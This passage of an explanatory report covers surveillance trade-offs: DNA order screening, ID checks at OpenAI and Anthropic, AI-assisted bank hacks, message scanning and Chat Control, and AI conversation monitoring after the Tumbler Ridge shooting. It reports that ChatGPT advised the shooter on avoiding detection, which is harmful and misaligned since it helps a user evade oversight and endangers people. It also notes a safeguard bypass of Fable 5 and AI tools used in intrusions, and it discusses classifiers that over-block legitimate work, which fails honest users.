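A second change comes when officials move from detecting an outbreak to finding out who caused it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a national ability to determine whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, with data sharing among health, agriculture, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Investigators who suspect an attack need names. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also propose keeping police away from monitoring data unless a statute allows it, which is hard to reconcile with this sharing. Much would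 depend on how narrowly legislators wrote the exception, and on whether it applied only after evidence of an attack.

### Screening the people who buy DNA

Sewage monitoring can detect an engineered pathogen only after it has begun to spread. Companies that make DNA to order may be able to stop an attacker earlier, but they have to screen their customers to do it.

A company that screens its orders compares the requested genetic sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and verifies who the customer is, usually from a name, an institution and a delivery address. If the sequence looks dangerous, staff ask what the customer intends to do with it. US government guidance from 2023 advises companies to keep order records for at least eight years and to report suspicious orders to the FBI. A company that follows this advice has years of records showing who ordered which genes, and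 the government may see some of them.

The rules have been weaker than this description suggests:

- **United States:** A 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. In August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues were still recommending that the government make screening of customers and sequences mandatory.
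- **United Kingdom:** The government published screening guidance in October 2024, but compliance was voluntary.
- **European Union:** The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a European Biotech Act. The proposal needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states before it could take effect.

Screening DNA orders is far more personal than pooled sewage sampling, but it affects far fewer people. Most customers are laboratories that already identify themselves to their suppliers, so they lose only a little more privacy. The harm is greater for a biologist without an institution, whom a cautious company might refuse, and for a firm whose orders reveal an unpublished product. Encrypted screening could hide the sequence from the company that checks it, but not the customer's identity.

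Closing the remaining gaps would require more surveillance. An attacker could split an order for a dangerous sequence among several suppliers so that each sees only a harmless piece. Suppliers could catch this by pooling their records, but this would create a shared database of what biologists are making. Attackers could also avoid suppliers by using a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want sellers to verify the buyers of these machines, and they want the machines to block sequences of concern. A machine can block these sequences privately by checking each order against a list stored on the machine. One that sends every sequence to the manufacturer would let the manufacturer monitor the laboratory's work continuously after the sale.

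## Does checking users' identity stop AI misuse, and what does it cost?

Companies that make DNA to order usually know who their customers are, because they have to ship them something. An AI company can serve someone for years while knowing only an email address and a payment card. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, now also ask some users for government ID. The checks let these companies give security professionals stronger tools and make it harder for a banned user to come back. They do little against attackers who use someone else's identity or another company's model. They also create collections of ID documents that hackers can steal, and make it easier for a company or a government to choose who may use the most capable AI.

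### How the checks work

OpenAI announced ID checks in April 2025, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may ask customers to verify themselves before using certain products, features or models. A business may have to supply registration documents, a tax number and a description of how it plans to use the AI. An individual photographs a passport or another physical ID and may have to add a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organization.

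In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for people who defend computer systems. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may want to repair the code or break into it. OpenAI's safeguards cannot always distinguish these aims, so they also obstruct honest security work. Under the program, users who verify their identity get fewer refusals.

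In April OpenAI added tiers to the program for defenders willing to verify themselves further, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak and divides it into a Blue tier and a more permissive Red tier. Individual members need a paid plan, a verified identity and, since 1 October 2026, a physical security key. The key is a small device that members use to sign in, and nobody can copy the secret stored on it, so a thief can't use an account with a stolen password alone.

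Anthropic began selective identity checks in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says a user may face a check when using certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks," or for other safety and compliance reasons. Anthropic does not list the capabilities or behavior that lead to a check, so users cannot know in advance what will require a passport. But a detailed list would help abusers avoid the checks.

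### Where the passport goes

Anthropic has hired Persona, which verifies identities for other businesses, to run its checks. Persona collects and stores the user's ID and selfie. Anthropic's staff can view these records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy the images. Anthropic also says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is, although the contract lets Persona use the data to improve its own fraud prevention.

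Anthropic decides how long Persona may keep the data, but its help page for users does not give a period. *We need to talk about org verification*, a customer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes Persona's policy on scans of facial geometry. Persona promised to destroy these scans once it had finished the verification or within three years of the person's last contact with it, depending on its client's instructions, unless a law or court order required it to keep them longer. The quoted passage does not cover the photograph of the ID. The customer also pointed out that Persona's clients can retrieve a user's ID through its software, so storing documents with a contractor doesn't necessarily keep them from the AI company.

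Authorities can demand the records too. Anthropic promises not to share them with third parties for marketing, but it may disclose them in response to valid legal process, such as a court order. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic also required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A court could therefore order Anthropic to hand over up to a month of a verified user's conversations as well as the passport record.

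### What the checks can achieve

Even if identity checks catch no attackers, they can reduce the harm from false positives in content scanning. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, because it considered it worse to let a dangerous one through. Suppose a hospital's network engineer wants to test the hospital's own login page and the model refuses. If the company can confirm where she works, it can relax the classifiers for her and keep them strict for unverified users. Without a check, it has to use the same setting for everyone.

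Identity checks also make bans more effective. An abuser who needs only a new email address can return within minutes at no cost. If each return instead required a new $50 identity, and the company banned the abuser every day, returning would cost about $1,500 a month. That would probably deter a bored teenager, but it would not deter a gang that expects to steal $1 million.

The third benefit is attribution. If police connect an attack to a verified account, they have a name to start from. The risk of being identified may deter a criminal who has a job and a home to lose. Attribution would do little against a single catastrophic attack, for the reasons Bostrom gives, so identity checks are better suited to repeated fraud.

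OpenAI and Anthropic explain these checks without giving figures for how much misuse they have prevented. The benefits are plausible, but nobody can yet compare them with the drawbacks the way researchers compared the deaths England's contact-tracing app prevented with the unnecessary warnings it sent.

### How attackers get around them

An identity check can confirm who someone is but not what they intend. A first-time attacker with a clean record and a real passport will pass. Others can avoid giving their own name by using stolen documents, or by paying someone to open an account. The effect of a check depends on the route the attacker takes:

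| Attacker's route | Effect of an ID check |
|---|---|
| Opens new accounts after each ban | Makes every return slower or more expensive |
| Uses a stolen or borrowed identity | Adds a cost, but may lead police to the wrong person |
| Uses their own identity for a first attack | Does not stop the attack, but leaves a record |
| Buys access from a reseller | May identify only the reseller |
| Downloads an open-weight model | None, because there is no account to verify |

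The last route is the hardest to close, though a person who rents computing power to run the model might face a customer check. How much this route matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the restricted ones. In mid-2026, RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, judged that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed sharply but that closed models still had an advantage in the most difficult work. An identity check therefore protects mainly against attacks that require this advantage, and only while it lasts.

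### The South Korean bank attacks

A series of attacks on South Korean banks in autumn 2026 shows several of these limits. At least nine banks were reportedly targeted from late September. Shinhan Bank alone reported that the attacks had exposed the personal information of about 25,000 customers. The American security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that automates penetration testing, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*).

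ARTEX has no AI model of its own and can connect to models from different companies. In this case it mainly used one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached that model through a reseller, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but ran some of those sessions on models from two other companies. Bot Mutiny notes that CrowdStrike's quoted findings don't specify which model ran the rest. A strict ID check at Anthropic might therefore have inconvenienced the attacker without ending the campaign.

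Blocking ARTEX itself would also be difficult. Choi (2026) reported in South Korea's Financial News that at least 50 copies and variants of the program were circulating.

CrowdStrike nevertheless found a possible suspect, and the published accounts of its search do not mention an ID check. The trail had four steps:

1. Researchers connected all the attacks to the same internet address.
2. The server at that address had a folder open to anyone, with a file of instructions for the AI.
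3. The file named a second server, where other open folders contained the attacker's AI chat histories.
4. In one chat, the user had asked for a security researcher's résumé and supplied a Telegram account, an age, an education and a home in China's Guangdong province.

These details pointed to a 26-year-old man, but CrowdStrike could not confirm that they belonged to the attacker. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a birth date given earlier in the chats did not match that age. A man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. As of Stanciuc's writing on 8 October, the authorities had not named or charged anyone.

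The investigation also depended on the attacker's carelessness, which was not unique. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes a similar open folder that investigators had found in June, from a campaign against government and financial systems. A careful criminal would leave less behind, and a verified account might then be the only lead, but such a criminal is also more likely to verify the account with someone else's passport.

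Better security at the banks might have prevented more harm than either method of finding the attacker. In CrowdStrike's view, AI supplied the tools and weak security let the attacker in (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). At one bank, the attacker broke into a service that loan brokers used to check applications. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a bank can repair such a service without requiring any AI user to show ID.

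### What age checks have shown

Few AI users have had to show ID so far, but age-verification laws have tested similar checks on a much larger scale. These laws require websites to check millions of ordinary adults to keep children out.

Documents collected for identity checks sometimes leak, and users can't change their face or date of birth as they would a leaked password. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had attacked a customer-service contractor and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of these users had submitted their documents to appeal a decision about their age. Even a company that promptly deletes images after routine checks can accumulate them during appeals, because an employee needs time to review them. In July 2025, hackers took about 13,000 selfies and ID photos from Tea, a dating-safety app that had used them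 to verify that its members were women.

Persona has had a reported security lapse of its own. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* (2026), a forum post with an AI-written summary, relays a report that researchers found 53 megabytes of the company's source code unprotected. This is weak evidence about the safety of users' documents, because the summary is second-hand and source code does not necessarily contain those documents.

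Identity checks also exclude people who lack the required documents. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. In the United States, a 2023 University of Maryland survey estimated that about 2.6 million adult citizens had no government photo ID. Australia's law against social media accounts for children under 16, which took effect in December 2025, requires platforms to offer an alternative to government ID. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require a physical document for their identity checks and reject student cards and digital IDs, including driver's licenses stored on a phone.

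Age checks have also spread to new uses. Louisiana began requiring them for pornography sites in 2023, and about half of US states had similar laws by the end of 2025. Britain's rules, in force since July 2025, also cover material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Australia extended age checks to social media, and platforms had closed about 4.7 million accounts there by January 2026. Utah and Texas passed laws in 2025 that would move the check to the app store, where it would affect even people downloading a weather app.

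Legislators made these extensions openly, unlike the secret or unauthorized uses of COVID-19 data. Still, each new law is easier to pass when companies already sell the technology and users are accustomed to it. The checks have also been easy to evade. After Britain's rules took effect, Proton, which sells software that can make a user appear to be in another country, reported that British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400 percent.

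Age checks can protect privacy more easily than identity checks meant to stop AI misuse. A website needs to know only whether a visitor is an adult, which an anonymous credential could prove without revealing a name. But an AI company that wants to ban a repeat offender or help the police has to recognize the same person later.

### Who decides who may use the tool

An identity check lets its operator refuse people access. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. Some Blue members also lost access because of a technical error by OpenAI, which apologized and invited them to reapply but did not guarantee that they would get it back. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user complained in 2025 that Persona had accepted their documents but OpenAI had still refused access. This is one person's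 account, but it is consistent with OpenAI's rule that verification is only one of several conditions.

People OpenAI refuses can keep their existing access or go to a competitor, which limits the harm of being refused. That harm grows if only a few companies have the most capable models, or if a government can tell all of those companies whom to exclude.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Formally, the company needed US permission before it could let any foreign national use the models, according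 to The Edge Singapore.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same. This account comes from a party to the dispute, and the letter itself did not detail the security concern.

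To obey the order, Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, explaining in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time." The ID check it had introduced two months earlier would not have solved the problem, because it covered only some users and accepted driver's licenses, which often do not show citizenship.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners," as Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also committed to give the government expanded early access to certain new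 models and to share information about misuse. Anthropic included no nationality check among the commitments it listed, so the government accepted closer inspection of users' requests without requiring the company to establish which country users come from.

Companies may collect nationality anyway in case there is another order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they needed controls to assess users' nationality. Such controls would have let American users keep their access in June. They would also have made the order much easier to sustain, because only foreigners would have lost access and fewer people with influence in Washington would have had a reason to complain.

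Besides influencing Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

A government can have good reasons to keep a dangerous tool from hostile states or criminals. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. RUSI also accepts that vetting experts before giving them stronger models can be reasonable, but asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and how someone can challenge a refusal. It contrasts the European Union's published legal powers to examine AI models with a US executive order of 2 June, under which a classified threshold determines which models the government may preview.

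RUSI also warns that the June order showed allied countries they could lose access to a leading American model overnight, which gives them a reason to rely on open-weight models instead. Singapore's national AI program already builds on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If many legitimate users make the same choice, developers will have more reason to improve the models that anyone can run without showing ID.

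## What happens when private messages and AI conversations are scanned?

Content scanning examines what a user writes or sends, so it might stop an attacker who has passed an identity check. Technology companies have scanned for child sexual abuse material for more than fifteen years. Police in some countries have counted how many of the resulting reports concerned crimes, and in Germany about half did in 2024. Scanning AI conversations for planned violence or hacking is newer, and AI companies publish examples of what they catch but little about their mistakes.

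### Three ways to scan

Fingerprint matching finds copies of images that someone has already identified as abuse. An ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely if one pixel changes, so scanners use a more tolerant kind. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft introduced in 2009, shrinks a picture to a small black-and-white version, divides it into squares and records how the brightness changes in each. This gives a list of numbers that stays nearly the same if someone resizes or recompresses the picture. In simplified form, the software compares a new picture's numbers *a* with a known picture's numbers *b* by adding up the differences:

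d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

It reports a match if *d* is below a chosen limit. A higher limit catches more edited copies, but also more innocent pictures that look similar. Matching cannot find an image that is not yet on the list.

Classifiers can find new material because they use past examples to estimate how likely an image or conversation is to be abusive. They also make more mistakes because they have to infer age and context. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. His phone copied the pictures to Google, whose software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. Police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

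Text is harder still to classify, because a grooming detector has to distinguish an adult winning a child's trust in order to abuse them from a flirting teenager or a kind aunt. The European Commission reported in 2022 that human reviewers could rule out about 12 of every 100 conversations that Microsoft's grooming detector flagged.

Client-side scanning runs either kind of software on the user's own device. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, and the company that carries the message cannot read it. Client-side scanning leaves this encryption intact but inspects the message before the phone encrypts it, so the sender can count on privacy only if the software finds nothing. The sender also cannot check what the software is looking for, because fingerprints do not show the pictures they came from.

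Apple designed the best-known system of this kind. In August 2021, it announced a plan for photos that iPhone users were about to upload to iCloud, its online storage service:

1. Apple would put a list of fingerprints on every phone, using only those that child-safety organizations in at least two countries had supplied.
2. The phone would compare each photo with the list and attach an encrypted result to the upload.
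3. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple could unlock small copies of the matching photos.
4. An employee would look at them and report any abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

The threshold makes accidental accusations very unlikely if false matches are independent. Suppose one innocent photo in a million matches by chance and an account holds 100,000 photos. The expected number of false matches is then 0.1, and the probability of 30 or more is roughly 0.1³⁰ / 30!, or less than one in 10⁶⁰. But false matches are not always independent, because people take dozens of nearly identical photos of the same scene. Within weeks, researchers also extracted Apple's fingerprinting software and produced pairs of unrelated images with the same fingerprint. Someone might therefore send an innocent person pictures built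 to trigger the system.

That October, Abelson, Anderson and other prominent security researchers argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) that client-side scanning creates serious risks for all of society, while its help to law enforcement is "at best problematic." They wrote that it can fail, be evaded, and be abused. Better engineering can reduce errors, but software that searches every phone for one kind of picture can search for another as soon as somebody changes the list. Apple said it would refuse any government that asked for this. It paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, later explaining that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance.

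### The European proposal

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse material that would have extended scanning to encrypted messages. Critics call it Chat Control. The Council, which represents the member governments, dropped the explicit obligation to scan in November 2025, according to commentary collected in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (2025). Critics replied that the Council's version would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily."

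Companies scanned private messages under a temporary exception to EU privacy law that lapsed in April 2026. In July, EU countries restored the exception until 2028 and left end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal exempt, according to *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (Euronews, 2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently scan messages, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026).

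The main dispute over a permanent law is whom companies may scan. The Council wants to let them scan all users voluntarily, while Parliament wants compulsory scanning limited to suspects, Meister explained in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026). Parliament also wants a judge to approve each search, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). A sixth round of talks on 29 September failed to settle the question, Rudl reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026).

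The two sides also disagree about what companies may search for. A German diplomatic cable from November lists at least nine governments that want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament would allow searches only for known images. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language briefing on the talks, summarizes the cable.

By late November, negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). But Reuter describes a document leaked on 1 December in which Ireland, as chair of the Council, proposed removing the explicit protection of encryption from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. Negotiators planned to finish on 8 December 2026 but had not yet agreed on the main points.

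#### The case for scanning

Supporters of scanning can point to the scale of the abuse. NCMEC received about 20.5 million reports worldwide in 2024, most of them from technology companies. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection group, argues that matching known images works, is already in use and protects privacy. A Commission representative quoted in the cable said legal uncertainty keeps some companies from scanning throughout the EU, which a permanent law could fix.

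Child-protection groups have a good reason to want classifiers as well as fingerprint matching. Fingerprint matching detects only known images, and the child in a new image may still be in danger. It would also miss grooming conversations that contain no images, when there was still time to prevent abuse.

Spain's representative said that a Spanish organization had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. This is a strong argument for checking material that strangers can view, but a weaker one for scanning private conversations, because the organization could presumably find the videos without reading anyone's messages.

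#### The objections

In December 2026, nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against the proposal. The German Bar Association argues that searching everyone without suspicion is still unlawful when companies do it voluntarily. It wants searches to require concrete suspicion, a named suspect and a judge's order, and it wants protection for what clients tell their lawyers.

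A German digital-rights group noted that the Commission's own evaluation of voluntary scanning did not clearly establish whether scanning on this scale was proportionate. Judging proportionality requires knowing how many reports were useful, not only how many companies scan and how many reports they send.

### What police found in the reports

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office counts how many of the reports it receives from NCMEC are relevant under German criminal law. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained a similar count from the Irish police.

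| Country and year | Reports received | What police found |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | 20% confirmed as abuse material |
| Germany, 2022 | about 136,500 | 66% criminally relevant |
| Germany, 2023 | about 180,300 | 50% criminally relevant |
| Germany, 2024 | about 205,700 | 52% criminally relevant |

These figures include more than scanner errors. Some reports start with a user's complaint, and some concern public posts. A picture may also be reportable under American law but legal in Germany. The Irish police did not confirm abuse material in 80 percent of their reports, but they classed only 11 percent as false positives.

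The German numbers support both sides. Police received about 106,000 relevant reports in 2024, some 16,500 more than in 2022, and they probably would not have learned of many of these crimes otherwise. But the total number of reports rose by about 69,000, so only about a quarter of the additional reports were relevant. Police also received about 99,000 files or messages in 2024 that did not concern a crime under German law, some of them private. The figures do not measure how much abuse the scanners missed.

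### How AI companies monitor conversations

An AI company can scan a chat without getting around encryption, because its model already has to process the user's words to respond. Fingerprint matching works for uploaded images but not for a newly written plan, so companies rely mainly on classifiers and other AI models to monitor conversations.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that look for signs of misuse in what users write and how they behave, sometimes across several conversations. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation and the messages around it. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation. Users can appeal a ban. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Anthropic's classifiers can also block a request immediately, as those for its Fable 5 model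 did.

Reviewers can look back only at conversations the company has kept. Under their usual 2025 rules, OpenAI and Anthropic removed chats from their systems within about 30 days of a user deleting them. Anthropic could keep conversations that broke its rules for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Courts can override these limits. In May 2025, an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve even deleted chats as evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. The requirement covered new chats until late September.

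Police and other agencies are asking for more of this data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. Requests for other data, such as account details, rose from 224 to 620. These numbers are small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 earlier requests for content.

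#### What the monitoring has caught

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, far more than it sent police about planned violence. Several reports can concern the same user or the same image, so the number of offenders is lower. OpenAI does not say what share of the reports police found to be criminal.

In its threat report of February 2026, OpenAI described banning accounts linked to romance scams, fake law firms and influence operations, as Reuters reported in *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Other accounts, probably from China, asked for information about people in the United States and the locations of federal buildings, and for help with face-swapping software, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

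Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user had asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. From those reports, OpenAI concluded that Chinese law enforcement was running a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. In this case, OpenAI helped expose a threat to other people's freedom by reading a user's conversations.

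Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The company noticed the campaign in September, banned the accounts, and warned the victims and the authorities.

These cases show that monitoring catches some serious misuse, but not how often, because each company chooses which cases to describe. To compare the benefit with the harm, one would also need to know how many innocent users' conversations the staff read and how many innocent users they banned.

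### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. She shot her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

She had described scenes of gun violence over several days in June 2025, and about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account and people reviewed it, but they found no "credible and imminent planning," then the threshold for a referral.

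British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company's review team recommended telling the police and that its leaders refused, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. The province says a single phone call could have prevented the killings. No court has tested these claims.

This is the strongest recent argument for more referrals. The scanner had flagged the right person, and people had read what she wrote. OpenAI could have reported her without collecting anything more about anyone. The ban achieved little because she opened a second account. O'Leary writes that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

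The contents of that account make the company's decision look worse. In *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) describes an investigation by the magazine *Mother Jones*, whose reporter read large parts of both accounts. The second contained long violent fantasies and discussions of firearms and explosives. ChatGPT had also reportedly advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. OpenAI has not said whether its systems ever flagged the second account. If they did not, looser referral rules would not have affected it, and the only chance to warn the police came in June 2025.

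OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, and some employees wanted to report more while the legal team argued for users' privacy, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*.

#### Replies to calls for more referrals

Three Canadian critics urged caution in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. Michael Geist, a law professor, saw little difference between reporting on chatbot users and having Google monitor people's emails for the police. He thought OpenAI's high threshold sounded reasonable from what he had heard, but he said this months before the details of the second account emerged. Mike Zajko, a sociologist, said police lack the expertise to judge much of the material that might suggest a risk, including messages from people with mental health problems. Sharon Polsky of the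 Privacy and Access Council of Canada questioned how far private companies should have to work for the state.

OpenAI added that too many referrals can distress young people and their families. A police visit can frighten a teenager who was writing a horror story. People who have violent thoughts may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could direct them to help. This chilling effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it among chatbot users.

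A referral also might not have saved anyone. By OpenAI's account, the police would have learned in June 2025 of violent writing but not of a plan, and their options would have depended on Canadian law. The most useful figure missing from O'Leary's letter is how many other users wrote similar things that month and harmed nobody, since even an accurate search for rare attackers mostly flags other people.

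The case therefore supports reporting a user sooner when trained reviewers have read the conversation and believe the user is dangerous. It gives much less support to scanning more conversations or sending police whatever a classifier flags.

Lawsuits may push companies further than that. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 after two other shootings, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. A company may face a large claim for damages if it fails to report a future killer, but someone who gets an unnecessary police visit may never learn why. Outsiders also have trouble checking for either kind of mistake. OpenAI is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents about the case, The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

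### How the list of forbidden content grows

It usually takes much less work to add a category to a scanner than to build one. Several systems have grown in this way:

- **Britain:** The telecoms company BT built a filter in 2004 to block websites with child abuse images. In 2011, the High Court ordered BT to use the same technology against a site that offered pirated films.
- **Terrorist material:** In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, a method already used against child abuse. The organization that took over the database later extended it to attackers' manifestos.
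- **China:** Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found in 2020 that WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, analyzed files sent between accounts registered outside China. It used the results to censor political content for users registered in China.
- **European police:** In a 2022 meeting about the EU's proposed law, officials at Europol, the EU's police agency, told the Commission that other areas of crime would also benefit from detection.

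Europol's remark was only a suggestion, and no EU law has followed from it. The British and Chinese cases are stronger evidence because a court or a company used the technology for another purpose.

The expansion of scanning is not inevitable. European negotiators spent four years on a proposal to scan encrypted messages and had provisionally narrowed it by late 2026. In March of that year, Parliament rejected automated assessment of unknown material by one vote, according to Breyer, so the result could easily have gone the other way.

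Within months, OpenAI understandably loosened its rules for referring users to the police. It used to look for credible and imminent planning, but now accepts that a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary writes that the company would report the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account under the new criteria. The broader standard will also cover more people who would never hurt anyone.

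Canada's AI minister said that OpenAI would also review old flagged cases under the new standard and report any that met it to the police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this. Such a review could give the police conversations that OpenAI's reviewers had once decided not to report, if the company still has them.

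## When does network monitoring become surveillance of people?

Unlike content scanners, which look for forbidden words and images, network defenders usually look for intruders and can often find them without learning much about anyone. A hospital can discover that one of its servers is sending files to an unknown address without reading about any patient. Network monitoring becomes surveillance of people when somebody can trace the records to a person or household and keeps them long enough to learn that person or household's habits. The danger grows if a government or company outside the network can search the records for other purposes.

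Official audits of the main American programs do not show how many attacks the programs stopped. Britain's cyber agency judged in November 2026 that good security practice could prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, so the case for wider monitoring depends on what monitoring would add to good security practice.

### What defenders collect

Defenders rely on four main kinds of records, which run roughly from least to most intrusive:

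| Record | What it can reveal about a person | What encryption hides |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic summaries | When they are online and which services they use | Very little, because the network needs addresses to deliver data |
| Domain-name lookups | Which sites they visit | The site names, but only if the lookups themselves are encrypted |
| Software activity on a device | Which programs they run and which files they open | Almost nothing, because the software sees data before encryption |
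| Full packet inspection | What they read and write | Most content, unless the inspector can decrypt it |

A traffic summary resembles an itemized phone bill. One line might show that a laptop sent 40 gigabytes to a foreign address at 2 a.m., which is a good reason to check whether someone is stealing data.

In a domain-name lookup, a computer requests a site's numerical address from an online directory. Malicious software often does this to find the server that controls it. When a person browses the web, the lookup reveals which site they visit but not which page. The site alone may reveal sensitive information, for example if it belongs to an addiction clinic.

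Security software on a device might detect that a text document has started a program that scrambles every file, a typical sign of ransomware. Packet inspection examines the data itself as it crosses the network, for instance to find a fragment of a known virus.

Encryption has partly reversed the order in the table. An internet provider that inspects encrypted web traffic learns the addresses, timing, volume and usually the name of the site, but not the content. Security software on the laptop can access much more. An employer can also set up its computers so that it can decrypt, inspect and re-encrypt their web traffic. The employer may then be able to see medical results that an employee opens on one of those computers.

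### A month in one household

Suppose an internet provider keeps one couple's traffic summaries and unencrypted DNS lookups for a month. It has no messages, search terms or web pages.

In the first week, someone looks up a fertility clinic's patient portal. The lookups recur every second morning, and soon someone also looks up a pharmacy that specializes in fertility drugs. One phone contacts a prayer-time app before dawn every day, at a time that shifts by a minute or so with the sunrise. Every Thursday evening, a laptop looks up the local site of a political party and then exchanges a steady stream of data for an hour, as in a video call. On the last day of the month, it contacts a payment site that handles donations only for that party.

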